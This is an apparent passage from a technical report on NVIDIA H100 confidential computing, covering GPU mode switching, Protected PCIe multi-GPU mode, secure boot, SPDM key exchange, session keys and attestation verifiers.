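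NVIDIA does not say whether the host can also read the reopened counters. It is safest to assume that it can and to use devtools mode only with data that need not stay secret. Another reason for caution is that a GPU in devtools mode fails attestation.

### How the mode changes

An administrator on the host normally changes the mode with a Python program published by NVIDIA. The program works without NVIDIA's GPU driver, which the host should not load because it would take control of the GPU and make it unavailable to the CVM.

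The change has five steps:

1. The administrator runs the program with the new mode: on, off or devtools. The management controller can send an equivalent command over its own connection.
2. The command changes a setting in the GPU's EEPROM, a small memory that keeps its contents without power. The GPU continues to run in its old mode.
3. The host triggers a function-level reset (FLR), a standard PCIe operation that resets one device without restarting the server. The new mode takes effect only with this reset.
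4. A lock blocks all access to the GPU's memory while the firmware scrubs it. The firmware also clears the registers and the SRAM, the small, fast memories inside the chip.
5. The firmware configures the firewall for the new mode, and the host can hand the GPU to a VM.

The lock and the scrub protect against cold boot attacks, in which someone restarts a machine and reads what the last program left in memory. Against an H100, the attacker would wait until a customer had loaded a model in CC-on, switch the GPU to CC-off and read the model through the BARs. The attack fails because the memory stays locked until the firmware has overwritten it. The reset also destroys the session keys, so any ciphertext the host copied earlier from the bounce buffers remains unreadable.

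A customer's GPU goes through the same reset whenever the driver in the CVM restarts. The driver loses its keys when it exits, and the GPU cannot negotiate new ones until an FLR has scrubbed it. The next session therefore starts with an empty GPU, whether it belongs to the same customer or another.

The setting persists across reboots and power cycles, according to the current *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026), so a GPU that a provider withdraws from confidential service stays in CC-on until someone changes it. PPCIe has a separate setting. A GPU cannot have both on at once, so the administrator has to turn one off before turning on the other. The guide's instructions for returning a server to normal operation include turning off both.

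NVIDIA's program cannot set the mode on a host that uses Secure Boot, which lets a machine start only signed system software. This is probably because Linux, when started under Secure Boot, stops ordinary programs from writing directly to a device's registers. The administrator has to disable Secure Boot or run the program inside a guest VM. Disabling Secure Boot weakens the host's defenses, though this matters less for a CVM, for which the host is already untrusted.

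Nertney (2023), in *Confidential Computing Deployment Guide*, wrote that only a privileged call from the host could move an H100 into or out of its confidential modes. The second workaround suggests that the administrator of a VM that controls the whole card can do it too, at least in some circumstances. If so, one tenant could leave a GPU in the wrong mode for the next, and the provider should check the setting at every handover.

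### Why an untrusted host can hold the switch

The CVM could not easily set the GPU's mode itself, because the GPU adopts its mode during a reset, before the CVM's driver has loaded or agreed on any keys. Cloud providers also need to move GPUs between customers who use confidential computing and customers who don't. Nertney's 2023 white paper includes an example server with four GPUs, where the hypervisor can change each GPU's mode as customers require.

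A hostile host could change the mode setting while a customer's program is running, but the GPU keeps its old mode until it resets. If the host then forces a reset, it gets an empty GPU and the customer loses the work in progress. This is a denial of service, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes.

The greater danger is that the host can supply a GPU in the wrong mode before the customer has loaded anything. The scrub does not protect against this, since the secrets arrive later, so the customer has to detect the problem through attestation. The host does not have the GPU's signing key, so it cannot pass off a GPU in CC-off as one in CC-on. NVIDIA's management program, nvidia-smi, can also display the mode from inside the CVM, but its output is unsigned and does not prove that the device is genuine.

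A GPU in devtools is harder to notice than one in CC-off because its encryption works normally. In CC-on, the driver accepts no work until someone in the CVM sets a ready switch, usually after a successful attestation. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed as a known issue that this switch is already set when a GPU starts in devtools. A customer who forgot to attest would therefore get no reminder and could load real data onto a GPU with its performance counters enabled. NVIDIA says that customers should attest before doing any work, and that attestation will identify a devtools GPU and fail. The host can therefore control the GPU's mode safely only if the customer verifies that mode through attestation.

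### Eight GPUs in one CVM

CC-on works with only one GPU per CVM. In the notes for the first general release, NVIDIA warned that assigning several GPUs to a VM would produce "undefined behavior". The one-GPU limit excluded many large models. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, more than an 80-gigabyte H100 can hold. Operators split such models across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink at every step.

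PPCIe was NVIDIA's solution for Hopper. It requires an HGX system, which has eight GPUs and four NVSwitches on one board. The NVSwitches route NVLink traffic between all the GPUs. The host passes all twelve devices to a single CVM. As in CC-on, data travels between the CVM and each GPU through encrypted bounce buffers.

To set up PPCIe mode, the administrator turns CC mode off on every GPU, turns PPCIe mode on for every GPU and switch, and resets them all. The customer then starts Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's software for running the switches, inside the CVM. This keeps control of Hopper's unencrypted network away from the host. In the 2026 guide's setup for Blackwell, Fabric Manager is installed on the host.

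The status display can mislead customers in PPCIe mode. The sample output in Nertney's 2026 guide shows "CC State: OFF", followed on the next line by "Multi-GPU Mode: Protected PCIe". A customer who checks only the first line would conclude that the GPUs were unprotected. A monitoring script written for single GPUs could report the same thing, so it needs a separate query for the multi-GPU mode.

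In PPCIe, attestation has to cover the NVSwitches as well as the GPUs, because the switches carry plaintext. A switch with altered firmware could copy or change a customer's data even if all eight GPUs were genuine. NVIDIA stated in its general availability announcement that attestation now measures the configuration of both GPUs and switches, and the release notes specify a separate verifier program for the mode.

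PPCIe also has to treat GPU memory differently from CC-on, where the NVLink firewall keeps every other GPU out of the CPR. NVIDIA's operations guide lists direct access to another GPU's memory as supported in PPCIe and as an error in single-GPU mode, so the firewall must let the other seven GPUs through in some way in PPCIe. But NVIDIA's announcement describes all GPU protections and firewalls as enabled, and does not explain how the NVLink firewall behaves in this mode.

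PPCIe is much less flexible than ordinary multi-GPU computing. NVIDIA supports it only on air-cooled HGX systems with all eight GPUs in one VM, and the GPUs can communicate directly only over NVLink. The only communication library PPCIe supports is NCCL, NVIDIA's library for exchanging data among GPUs. The driver cannot rotate the encryption keys, so a customer has to shut down the CVM and launch it again to get new ones.

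Nsight and similar developer tools do not work in PPCIe mode either, and NVIDIA offers no multi-GPU counterpart to devtools mode on Hopper. A developer can measure encryption overhead on one GPU in devtools mode, or profile eight GPUs with protection off, but cannot use these tools to profile the protected eight-GPU system. This limitation matters because programs that use eight GPUs tend to have the most complicated performance problems.

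### The exposure of NVLink traffic

The all-or-nothing rule improves security. If the host could give four GPUs to one customer and four to another, both customers' plaintext might pass through the same switches. In PPCIe, every GPU and switch on the network belongs to the same CVM, so neither the host nor another customer has a device there that could read the traffic. A software attacker would first have to compromise the CVM or the firmware of one of its devices.

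A physical attack is a more direct way to compromise data on NVLink. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirmed that such an attack is possible, but listed some practical obstacles. NVLink is proprietary, so an attacker may find it hard to obtain an analyzer that can decode the traffic. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board to insert a probe, which might disturb the signal enough to slow the system or corrupt data, and the customer could notice this.

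These obstacles probably rule out a casual thief, but none of them is cryptographic. The respondent only assumed that NVLink analyzers are harder to obtain than PCIe ones. A well-funded attacker who owns the servers could practice on spare boards until the probe caused no visible errors. Plaintext traffic also has no AES-GCM tags, so a probe that could alter the signal might change a model's intermediate results without triggering a cryptographic check.

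The forum reply explains that NVIDIA made an "explicit tradeoff between performance and security" in PPCIe to meet customer demand. NVIDIA's announcement also lists the removal of NVLink encryption as a way to improve performance. Neither source gives a figure for the speed gained.

NVIDIA's description of the threats changed along with the product. In 2023, Nertney's first example of an attack on confidentiality was a person reading a tenant's data from the physical PCIe or NVLink connections. The corresponding passage in the 2025 edition by Nertney and Mandakolathur mentions only PCIe. In both editions, NVIDIA promises protection against probes on "buses such as PCIe and DDR memory", which does not clearly include or exclude NVLink. On Hopper, the "basic physical attacks" in scope do not include attacks on NVLink, though a customer who read only the list of threats in scope might expect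 them to.

Whether the tradeoff is reasonable depends on which attackers the customer is worried about. PPCIe should keep out a cloud provider's remote administrators, which may be all the protection a company worried about stolen credentials needs. It protects much less against an operator willing to modify its own hardware. A customer worried about such an operator can use CC-on if the model fits on one GPU, or move to Blackwell.

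### What NVIDIA planned and what it shipped

Hopper did not deliver everything announced in the 2023 white paper. The paper described three ways to assign H100s to a confidential VM: one GPU, several GPUs, or part of a GPU. Nertney wrote that every H100 would support all three, each in CC-off, CC-on and CC-devtools modes.

NVIDIA originally planned for multiple GPUs to exchange encrypted NVLink traffic through bounce buffers in their unprotected memory. Nertney acknowledged at the time that this would reduce throughput, and NVIDIA dropped the NVLink encryption when it introduced PPCIe.

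PPCIe on Hopper does not encrypt NVLink traffic, according to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* The reply corrected a user who had assumed that Hopper encrypts this traffic at a huge cost in speed. Blackwell has cryptographic hardware for NVLink that works at or near the link's full speed. A user in the thread later confirmed that systems with eight B200s, a Blackwell model, worked with full NVLink encryption on driver 590.

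Hopper did not get support for sharing one GPU among several confidential VMs either. The plan relied on vGPU, NVIDIA's software for dividing a GPU among VMs, and on SR-IOV, a PCIe standard that lets one device appear as several. In 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described only passthrough of whole GPUs and stated that VMs do not share them. NVIDIA's operations guide from that year also lists Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), which splits a GPU into isolated hardware partitions, as unsupported. A customer with a small model therefore has to rent a whole H100 to run it confidentially.

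NVIDIA has not explained why it abandoned partitioning, but sharing a GPU would have complicated the design considerably. The CPR's firewalls separate the GPU from the outside world, but tenants on one GPU would also need protection from each other inside the region, with separate keys and attestation. Resetting the GPU when one tenant left would also scrub the whole GPU and destroy the other tenants' work.

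On Hopper, a confidential VM can have one GPU or eight. A customer who needs two or four has to take all eight and accept unencrypted NVLink traffic. In its August 2025 notes, NVIDIA called the limit of one GPU per CVM in CC mode temporary and expected a future release to remove it. NVIDIA has since removed it only on Blackwell. The April 2026 deployment guide adds a multi-GPU confidential mode for the B200, but for Hopper it still lists only single-GPU confidential computing and multi-GPU PPCIe, on AMD's Milan and Genoa processors and Intel's Emerald Rapids.

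Mixing modes on one server also took time. The August 2025 release was the first to support several CVMs on the same machine, each with its own GPU, although the 2023 white paper had already shown a hypervisor managing GPUs individually. NVIDIA's system for confidential containers, which runs packaged applications inside CVMs, remains stricter: the operator must configure every GPU on a host for confidential computing and assign them all to one container VM, according to *Supported Platforms*. Read literally, this restricts the single-GPU mode to hosts with one GPU. The system's first general release supports the H100 both singly and in PPCIe, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

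Firmware also limits an operator's choices. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* recommends HGX firmware 1.7.0 for PPCIe because version 1.6.0 could make a GPU disappear from the bus during startup. The August 2025 driver release requires at least version 1.8.0, and NVIDIA does not support downgrading from 1.8.0 to 1.7.1 or earlier.

### The four modes compared

The table shows the configurations that NVIDIA supports on Hopper. An attestation passes only if the firmware and the other measurements are also correct.

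| Mode | GPUs per VM | What the system encrypts | Developer tools | Attestation result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-off | One or more, in an ordinary VM | Nothing | All | No proof of protection |
| CC-on | One per CVM | Traffic between CVM and GPU | Counters disabled, Nsight Systems blocked | Pass |
| CC-devtools | One per CVM | Traffic between CVM and GPU | Profiling and debugging allowed | Fail |
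| PPCIe | Eight per CVM, with four NVSwitches | Traffic between CVM and GPUs, but not NVLink | Nsight unsupported | Pass, if all GPUs and switches pass |

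## Secure boot, the SPDM session and the keys derived from it

After a reset, an H100 in confidential mode has empty memory and closed firewalls, but it shares no key with the CVM. Before the CVM can send it secrets, the GPU has to load its main firmware through memory that the host can alter, and the driver and the GPU have to agree on a secret by exchanging messages that the host can read.

### The three microcontrollers

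Three microcontrollers on the H100 chip handle startup and security. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and checks the firmware that runs after it. The GSP initializes the rest of the GPU and manages it from then on. It has its own AES hardware and communicates only with NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver, which runs in the kernel of the CVM's operating system. SEC2 checks signed commands, decrypts data and wipes freed GPU memory. It also accepts work from the CUDA user-mode driver, a library that runs inside each CUDA program.

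A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller* gives the startup order as FSP, GSP, SEC2. On some boards, a separate chip, the external root of trust (EROT), starts before all three. The EROT controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware and any updates to it. The EROT and the FSP's boot ROM, a program fixed in the chip at manufacture, both authenticate the FSP's firmware before it runs.

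NVIDIA added these checks over several generations. According to Nertney, the V100 authenticated its firmware, the T4 also encrypted it, and Ampere GPUs introduced the external chip. Hopper then simplified the startup sequence for the driver. *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that on Ampere the driver had to extract code from the video BIOS, manage both SEC2 and the GSP, and direct an intermediate program that loaded the main firmware. On Hopper, the driver sends one message to the FSP.

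### From reset to running firmware

Gu and colleagues traced the launch sequence in NVIDIA's open-source kernel-mode driver. It has six main steps:

1. The FSP completes its own secure boot before the driver loads.
2. The driver unpacks two firmware images that NVIDIA ships with it. The GSP-FMC is a small first-stage program, and the GSP Resource Manager (GSP-RM) is the GSP's main firmware. The driver puts both in shared memory and records how much GPU memory they will need.
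3. The driver sends the FSP a Chain of Trust message, which contains the address of the GSP-FMC, a hash of it, a signature and a public key.
4. The FSP copies the GSP-FMC, verifies its signature and allows it to run.
5. The GSP-FMC sets aside GPU memory, copies the GSP-RM into it and verifies that image too.
6. The GSP-FMC starts the GSP-RM.

In kernel source code from NVIDIA (2026), the third step uses a SHA-384 hash and an RSA-3072 key and signature. Gu and colleagues expand FMC as "First Mutable Code", meaning the first program in the sequence that NVIDIA can update, while the Linux documentation expands it as "Falcon Microcontroller", after an older NVIDIA design.

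The host can read both images in shared memory, but they contain no customer secrets. If the host alters an image, the signature check fails and the GPU does not start. The FSP has to copy the GSP-FMC before verifying it, because a host could otherwise replace the image between the check and the copy. Once the firmware has loaded, hardware prevents changes to it until the next reset.

The public key arrives in the same message as the signature, so an attacker could sign altered firmware with a new key and send that key along. To stop this, the FSP must compare the key with a value it already trusts, though Gu and colleagues do not describe how it does so. The signature check does not stop a rollback to an old release, which the customer has to detect through attestation.

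### Which engine sets the mode and signs the evidence

The sources disagree about which engine puts the GPU into confidential mode. Gu and colleagues note that the 2023 talk by Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud assigned this task and attestation to the FSP, while NVIDIA's patents assigned both to SEC2. They suggest that NVIDIA moved functions between engines as the architecture developed.

The boot order suggests that the FSP sets up the PCIe firewall. The firewall has to be in place before the GPU enables PCIe, but the GSP's firmware arrives from the driver over PCIe, and SEC2 starts only after the GSP. The FSP is therefore the only one of the three known to be running early enough. According to a comment in another kernel source file from NVIDIA (2026), Hopper's boot sequence does not use SEC2. Neither point is conclusive, since SEC2 could run early code of its own that is not visible to the driver.

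The evidence suggests that the GSP handles attestation. According to the forum reply, the GSP has an SPDM partition, which reads and writes messages, and an attestation partition, which signs them. The certificates that Gu and colleagues extracted from an H100 support this account, because the device identity certificate corresponds to the GSP's boot ROM. But elsewhere in their paper, they follow the patents and say that only SEC2 can access the identity key.

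Gu and colleagues argue that the choice of engine doesn't affect security, since the customer has to trust both the FSP and SEC2 anyway. This is true as long as both work as designed. If either had a flaw, it would matter which one held the identity key, because programs in the CVM can submit work to SEC2 and so have more opportunity to attack it.

### Why the session comes before the main firmware

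Gu and colleagues are also inconsistent about when the driver and the GPU agree on keys. In one passage they place the SPDM session before the GSP-RM launches, but in their description of the boot steps the negotiation begins once the GSP is active, after the GSP-RM has started.

The SPDM session must exist before the GSP-RM boots, according to the driver source code cited in the forum thread *Why SPDM session must be established before GSP-RM boots*. A reply in the thread explains that nearly every later step depends on the session, because the driver encrypts all subsequent boot commands. In confidential mode, the handshake therefore takes place before the last of the six boot steps. The GSP can probably respond this early because its SPDM partition is separate from the GSP-RM.

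### The SPDM handshake

SPDM is a standard from the DMTF, which develops specifications for managing computer hardware. In SPDM, a requester sends requests to a responder, which replies. For the H100, the requester is NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver in the CVM, and the responder runs on the GSP. According to the forum thread *About SPDM and Attestation on NVIDIA GPUs apart from the H100 CC?*, NVIDIA had already used SPDM in Ampere Protected Memory.

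The standard allows a device to use SPDM without setting up encryption. NVIDIA (2025) describes such a case for its network devices, which use the protocol to report measurements and have no key-exchange command. The H100 needs the longer version of the protocol, which creates a secured session:

| Request from the driver | Reply from the GPU |
|---|---|
| GET_VERSION | The SPDM versions that the GPU supports |
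| GET_CAPABILITIES | Its optional features, such as key exchange |
| NEGOTIATE_ALGORITHMS, with the algorithms the driver accepts | The algorithms selected from that list |
| GET_DIGESTS (optional) | Hashes of its certificate chains, so that a requester can recognize a chain it already has |
| GET_CERTIFICATE | A certificate chain |
| KEY_EXCHANGE, with a Diffie-Hellman value | The GPU's own Diffie-Hellman value and a signature over the exchange so far |
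| FINISH, with a check value computed from the new secret | Confirmation that the session is open |

NVIDIA's *SPDM Object Module*, the file in the open-source driver that runs this exchange, hardcodes the only supported configuration. After the first three requests, it stops if the agreed settings differ from that configuration, so a host that edited the messages to impose a weaker algorithm would make the setup fail. The driver also allows only one Diffie-Hellman session and does not allow retries or sessions based on a key installed in advance.

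The GPU's identity key uses a 384-bit elliptic curve, according to Nertney. NVIDIA's network devices combine a curve of this size with the SHA-384 hash for SPDM, so the H100 probably does the same.

### How two ends agree on a secret in public

In a Diffie-Hellman exchange, both sides know a base *g* and a prime *p*, which need not be secret. The driver picks a random number *a* and sends *A* = *g*ᵃ mod *p*, the remainder after dividing *g*ᵃ by *p*. The GPU picks *b* and sends *B* = *g*ᵇ mod *p*. The driver then computes *B*ᵃ mod *p* and the GPU computes *A*ᵇ mod *p*. Both results equal *g*ᵃᵇ mod *p*, the shared secret *Z*.

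For example, take *p* = 23, *g* = 5, *a* = 6 and *b* = 15. The driver sends 8, the GPU sends 19, and both compute *Z* = 2. The host sees 23, 5, 8 and 19, and with numbers this small it could find *a* by trying every possibility. Real systems use far larger numbers, or the equivalent operation on an elliptic curve, and no known method on an ordinary computer can reverse the calculation in a useful time. A large quantum computer could, so an attacker who records the handshake and the encrypted traffic today might be able to decrypt the traffic later.

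The GPU's long-term keys only sign messages and do not encrypt *Z*. Someone who extracted the identity key from a discarded H100 could impersonate that GPU but could not decrypt recordings of its past sessions.

### The attack from the middle

A host that relays the messages can also replace them. It could answer the driver with its own Diffie-Hellman value, open another exchange with the GPU, and then decrypt and re-encrypt everything that passed between the two. To prevent this, the GPU's KEY_EXCHANGE reply includes a signature over the exchanged values, which the host cannot forge without the GPU's private key.

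The signature proves little, however, unless someone checks that the matching certificate comes from NVIDIA, and the driver does not appear to do so during the handshake. In the *SPDM Object Module*, the function that should verify the certificate chain accepts any chain. According to a comment in the code, this substitute function avoids compatibility problems with libspdm, the library that implements the protocol, and the verifier, the attestation program that the customer runs after boot, is responsible for the check.

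A hostile host may therefore be able to complete a handshake with the driver using a forged certificate. The attack should fail during attestation, when the verifier traces the certificates back to NVIDIA's root certificate, but only if the verifier checks the chain used in the handshake. Otherwise, the host could open the session with a false chain and pass on a genuine one afterward. The driver's session record has a field for the attestation certificate chain, which suggests that the driver saves the chain for the verifier. Until attestation succeeds, the CVM shares keys with a device that has not been verified as an H100.

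The host can also drop or corrupt messages. The driver allows no retries, so this prevents the session from opening, a denial of service that reveals no key.

### From one secret to many keys

The driver and the GPU do not use *Z* directly as an encryption key. The SPDM standard passes it through HMAC, a function that mixes a key with a message to produce a short value from which nobody can work back to the key. In simplified form, the calculation is:

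- *H* = HMAC(0, *Z*), the handshake secret
- *M* = HMAC(*s*, 0), the master secret, where *s* is a value derived from *H*
- *E* = Expand(*M*, "exp master", *t*), the export master secret, where *t* is a hash of the handshake messages

Expand is a function built from HMAC that produces new keys from an existing one. Because *t* depends on the handshake messages, the driver and the GPU would compute different values of *E* if the host altered a message that one of them received. Their check values would also differ, so the handshake would fail before they used any keys.

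The standard defines *M* as the source of the keys that encrypt later SPDM messages, and *E* as a secret that the two ends can use for other purposes. NVIDIA's driver retrieves *E*, and can do so only once because the code then erases *E* from the SPDM library's memory and refuses further requests. Gu and colleagues call *E* the master secret from which the driver and the GPU derive all their session keys.

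A common way to derive several keys from one secret, *E*, is to apply a function such as Expand with a different label for each key. Anyone who has *E* and the labels can compute every key, but someone who obtains one derived key cannot use it to recover *E* or compute the others. Both ends can derive the keys separately, so the keys never need to cross the bus.

The driver keeps its copies of the keys in the CVM's private memory. On the GPU, the keys are stored in slots that the hypervisor cannot access, according to Nertney. The host can therefore read the public Diffie-Hellman values, the certificates and the signatures, but not *Z*, *E* or any session key.

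### The 44 session keys

Gu and colleagues list every key that the H100 and its driver derive. In the key names, "h2d" means host to device and "d2h" means device to host, where "host" means the CVM and not the untrusted machine around it. The *x* is the copy engine's number.

| Engine | Keys | What they protect | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSP | `cpu_gsp_locked_rpc`, `gsp_cpu_locked_rpc` | Commands from the driver and the GSP's replies | 2 |
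| GSP | `cpu_gsp_dma`, `gsp_cpu_dma` | Memory transfers through the GSP | 2 |
| GSP | `gsp_cpu_replayable_fault` | Reports of memory faults after which the GPU can retry the access | 1 |
| GSP | `gsp_cpu_non_replayable_fault` | Reports of other memory faults | 1 |
| SEC2 | `cpu_sec2_data_user`, `cpu_sec2_hmac_user` | Data and commands from CUDA programs | 2 |
| SEC2 | `cpu_sec2_data_kernel`, `cpu_sec2_hmac_kernel` | Data and commands from kernel drivers | 2 |
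| SEC2 | `cpu_sec2_data_scrubber`, `cpu_sec2_hmac_scrubber` | Requests to wipe freed memory | 2 |
| Copy engines | `lce{x}_h2d_user`, `lce{x}_d2h_user` | Transfers for CUDA programs | 16 |
| Copy engines | `lce{x}_h2d_kernel`, `lce{x}_d2h_kernel` | Transfers for kernel drivers | 16 |
| **Total** | | | **44** |

The GSP and SEC2 have six keys each. The other 32 belong to eight logical copy engines, which software sees and which control the physical engines that move the data. Each logical engine has four keys, one for each direction in user mode and one for each direction in kernel mode.

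The SEC2 keys all protect traffic from the CVM to the GPU, because SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt. Its "data" keys are for encryption, while its "hmac" keys authenticate commands without encrypting them. The two fault keys protect traffic from the GPU to the CVM, since only the GPU reports memory faults.

### Why the keys are separate

Separate keys for each direction help keep IVs from repeating under one key. If the driver and the GPU shared a key and started counting from the same number, they would soon use the same IV for different messages. With two keys, they can count independently.

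Using separate keys for each direction also prevents reflection, an attack in which the host returns a message to its sender. If the driver sends the GSP an encrypted command and the host copies it into the reply queue, the driver will check it with the key for incoming traffic, and the tag will not match.

Eight independent sets of copy-engine keys should also make it easier for the engines to run in parallel, since none has to coordinate its IVs with the others. Within one engine, several channels (queues through which software submits work) can share a key, but each channel has its own IVs.

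The division between user and kernel keys limits what an ordinary program in the CVM can do. The CUDA user-mode driver runs inside the program and needs keys to encrypt its data there, but Gu and colleagues found that it requests only the user keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. A faulty CUDA program that leaked these would not reveal the keys that the UVM driver uses to move memory pages or those that protect commands to the GSP.

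The list has no per-program keys, and all channels of the same type on a logical copy engine share keys, so two CUDA programs in one CVM may use the same keys. The design therefore has to rely on other mechanisms, such as ordinary memory isolation, to protect one program from another. An attacker who controls the CVM's kernel could read every key from the kernel-mode driver.

Reserving a key for one purpose prevents a valid message from being accepted in the wrong place. For example, a request to wipe memory carries a tag made with the scrubber key. If the host copied that request into a CUDA program's channel, SEC2 would check the tag with a different key and reject the request.

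### How long a session lasts

The keys last only as long as the session. While the session is open, the driver and the GPU exchange periodic heartbeat messages to confirm that it is still active. During setup, the driver rejects the GPU if it proposes an unexpected heartbeat interval. To close the session, the driver has the GPU shut down its side, then clears its own SPDM data even if the shutdown reported an error.

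According to a comment in the *SPDM Object Module*, restarting the handshake after an error is valid, though the responder may not support it. After a working session ends, however, the GPU needs a function-level reset (FLR) and a scrub before it accepts another session.

This rule protects the data still on the GPU. The GPU cannot determine whether a new driver belongs to the same customer as the old one. If it allowed a new session without a scrub, the host could end the customer's session, attach the GPU to a VM the host controls and load NVIDIA's driver there. That driver would receive valid keys and could have the GPU encrypt and return whatever the customer had left in the CPR.

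The rule causes a practical problem because Linux normally shuts down the GPU's driver state when no program is using the device. On an ordinary H100 this briefly delays the start of the next program, but in confidential mode it destroys the session keys. A researcher who ran one CUDA script and read the results before starting another would have to reset the GPU, then complete a new handshake and attestation, before the second script could run.

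NVIDIA therefore requires customers to run a background program, `nvidia-persistenced`, inside the CVM. It holds the GPU open so that the kernel-mode driver always has at least one user, and otherwise sleeps, using no GPU resources. Customers must also enable its persistence mode, which they can do with `nvidia-smi`. The session then survives when no CUDA program is running, but not when the CVM restarts or the host performs a reset.

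## Attestation and the switch that admits workloads

When the SPDM session opens, the driver in the CVM shares keys with a device it has not yet identified. Before sending any data, the customer needs to know that the device is a genuine, unrevoked NVIDIA GPU in CC-on mode, running known firmware. The GPU supplies signed evidence of its identity, mode and firmware. The verifier checks this evidence and queries NVIDIA for the GPU's revocation status. The evidence does not identify the CVM that is using the GPU. In October 2025, researchers exploited this gap to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running programs with no protection.

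### The identity key and the certificate chain

During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the fuses of each H100, where nobody can change it. According to Nertney, NVIDIA keeps the matching public key and destroys every other copy of the private key.

The GPU signs its reports with a second key, the attestation key, rather than with this identity key. At each full reset, it derives the attestation key pair from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware, then uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the new public key. The derivation is deterministic, so the attestation key stays the same across resets unless the measured firmware changes.

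This should limit the damage from a firmware flaw. An attacker might steal the attestation key from a GPU with a faulty release, but the key's certificate contains an identifier for that firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, a reference list of the results a verifier reports, lists a check that compares this identifier with the attestation report. The attacker therefore could not use the stolen key to pretend the GPU runs the corrected release.

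The chain that Gu and colleagues extracted from an H100 has five certificates:

| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | Contains the public key that verifies the report |
| Device identity | GPU | Identifies this particular GPU |
| Provisioner | Driver | Verifies the signature on the device identity certificate |
| Model | Driver | Links the provisioner to the root |
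| Root | Driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy | Serves as the starting point for trust in NVIDIA |

The substitution in the last row protects against a compromised driver, which could create its own root certificate and a full chain of validly signed certificates beneath it. That chain fails verification if the verifier uses a copy of NVIDIA's root certificate that it already holds.

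A valid certificate chain proves that NVIDIA made the GPU, but NVIDIA may since have revoked the GPU's certificate, for instance because someone extracted the identity key. The verifier therefore queries NVIDIA's revocation service through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Each query includes a random number that the signed reply must repeat, so an attacker cannot replay a reply from before the revocation.

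### The nonce and the measurements

The verifier protects the GPU's report against replay in the same way. It generates a random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, and sends it to the GPU, which includes it in the report and signs the report. A host that saved a report from last month, when the GPU had different firmware, cannot reuse it because it doesn't contain the new nonce.

The report uses the standard SPDM 1.1 measurements response format. Each of its 64 records contains a cryptographic hash of something the GPU has measured, such as a piece of firmware or a group of settings. A separate block identifies the driver and the VBIOS (the firmware stored in the card's flash memory).

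The GPU keeps the measurements in hardware that firmware can add to but not overwrite. In the usual form of this technique, adding a measurement *x* changes a slot's value from *m* to *m*′ = *H*(*m* ∥ *x*), the hash of the old value followed by *x*. The final value therefore depends on every measurement added to the slot and on their order. Later firmware cannot restore the slot to an earlier value, because it would have to find an input that hashes to that value.

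The measurements cover registers that NVIDIA chose for their importance to security, including those that show whether the GPU finished configuring itself for CC-on. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would take too long, and NVIDIA could not predict the correct results. A change to unmeasured state would not affect the report.

### Comparison with the reference values

To check the hashes in an attestation report, the verifier needs the correct values, which NVIDIA publishes in signed files called reference integrity manifests (RIMs). The driver and VBIOS have separate manifests because NVIDIA releases them on separate schedules. The verifier reads both versions from the report, downloads the matching manifests and checks their signatures, certificates and revocation status. It also confirms that the two manifests do not both define a value for the same record. Then it compares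 each measurement with the values that the manifests allow, and a single mismatch normally makes the attestation fail.

A match shows that the firmware is an NVIDIA release, but the release may be old. A sample list of manifests on a wiki of the IETF, the internet standards body, includes driver 535.104.05, which predates the general release of confidential computing. Old manifests apparently stay available, and a rollback to an old release could pass the comparison unless NVIDIA had revoked that release's manifest. The verifier reports both version numbers, so a customer can set minimum versions and reject anything older.

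The name "driver manifest" is misleading. One developer loaded a modified version of NVIDIA's kernel driver, and attestation still passed. A reply in the forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* explains that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, not the driver itself, which runs on the CPU.

This limitation is serious because the driver holds the session keys, and an altered driver could leak them without affecting the GPU's report. The customer has to verify the driver through the CPU's attestation, which measures the CVM as it starts. The developer in the thread suggested extending those checks to the driver with IMA or dm-verity, two Linux features that detect changes to files and disks.

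Attestation can also fail when nothing is wrong. NVIDIA can repair some Hopper GPUs by permanently disabling a faulty memory channel, which changes the measurements. Drivers before version 550.127.05, including 550.54.14 and 550.54.15, do not recognize the change as legitimate, according to an NVIDIA advisory. NVIDIA recommends upgrading. Operators who have not upgraded have to find out whether each failure comes from a repair or an attack, and may be tempted to ignore the failures.

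### Local and remote verifiers

NVIDIA offers two main ways to run these checks. The local verifier is an open-source Python program that runs inside the CVM. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) receives the evidence over the internet, runs the comparison on NVIDIA's servers and returns a signed token with the results.

| | Local verifier | NRAS |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | A program in the CVM | NVIDIA |
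| What the user must trust, besides NVIDIA's hardware, certificates and manifests | The verifier program and the CVM it runs in | NVIDIA's servers and their policy |
| What the user receives | A result inside the CVM | A signed token that others can check |
| What happens offline | It fails, because it cannot get manifests or revocation status | It fails, because it cannot send the evidence |

The local verifier is more transparent, since anyone can read its code. But a CVM that uses it has to trust it implicitly, and a remote customer who receives only a "pass" has to trust the CVM as well. That customer can check an NRAS token with NVIDIA's public keys and compare its nonce with the one the customer chose. Comparing the nonces is useful because NRAS's replay protection is limited. In Nertney's 2023 description, each server instance stores a GPU's nonces for 24 hours, and only that instance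 rejects a repeated nonce.

According to Nertney, NRAS also has a policy step that lets NVIDIA accept a GPU despite known mismatches. The token goes to the relying party, which decides whether to use the GPU and can apply a stricter policy.

NVIDIA's *Advanced Documentation* labels NRAS the "Most Secure" option. That label is reasonable for a customer who worries about a tampered verifier in the CVM, but less so for one who wants to depend on NVIDIA as little as possible. According to an NVIDIA privacy notice, the company also collects data on users of its services, including IP addresses and certificates that uniquely identify each GPU.

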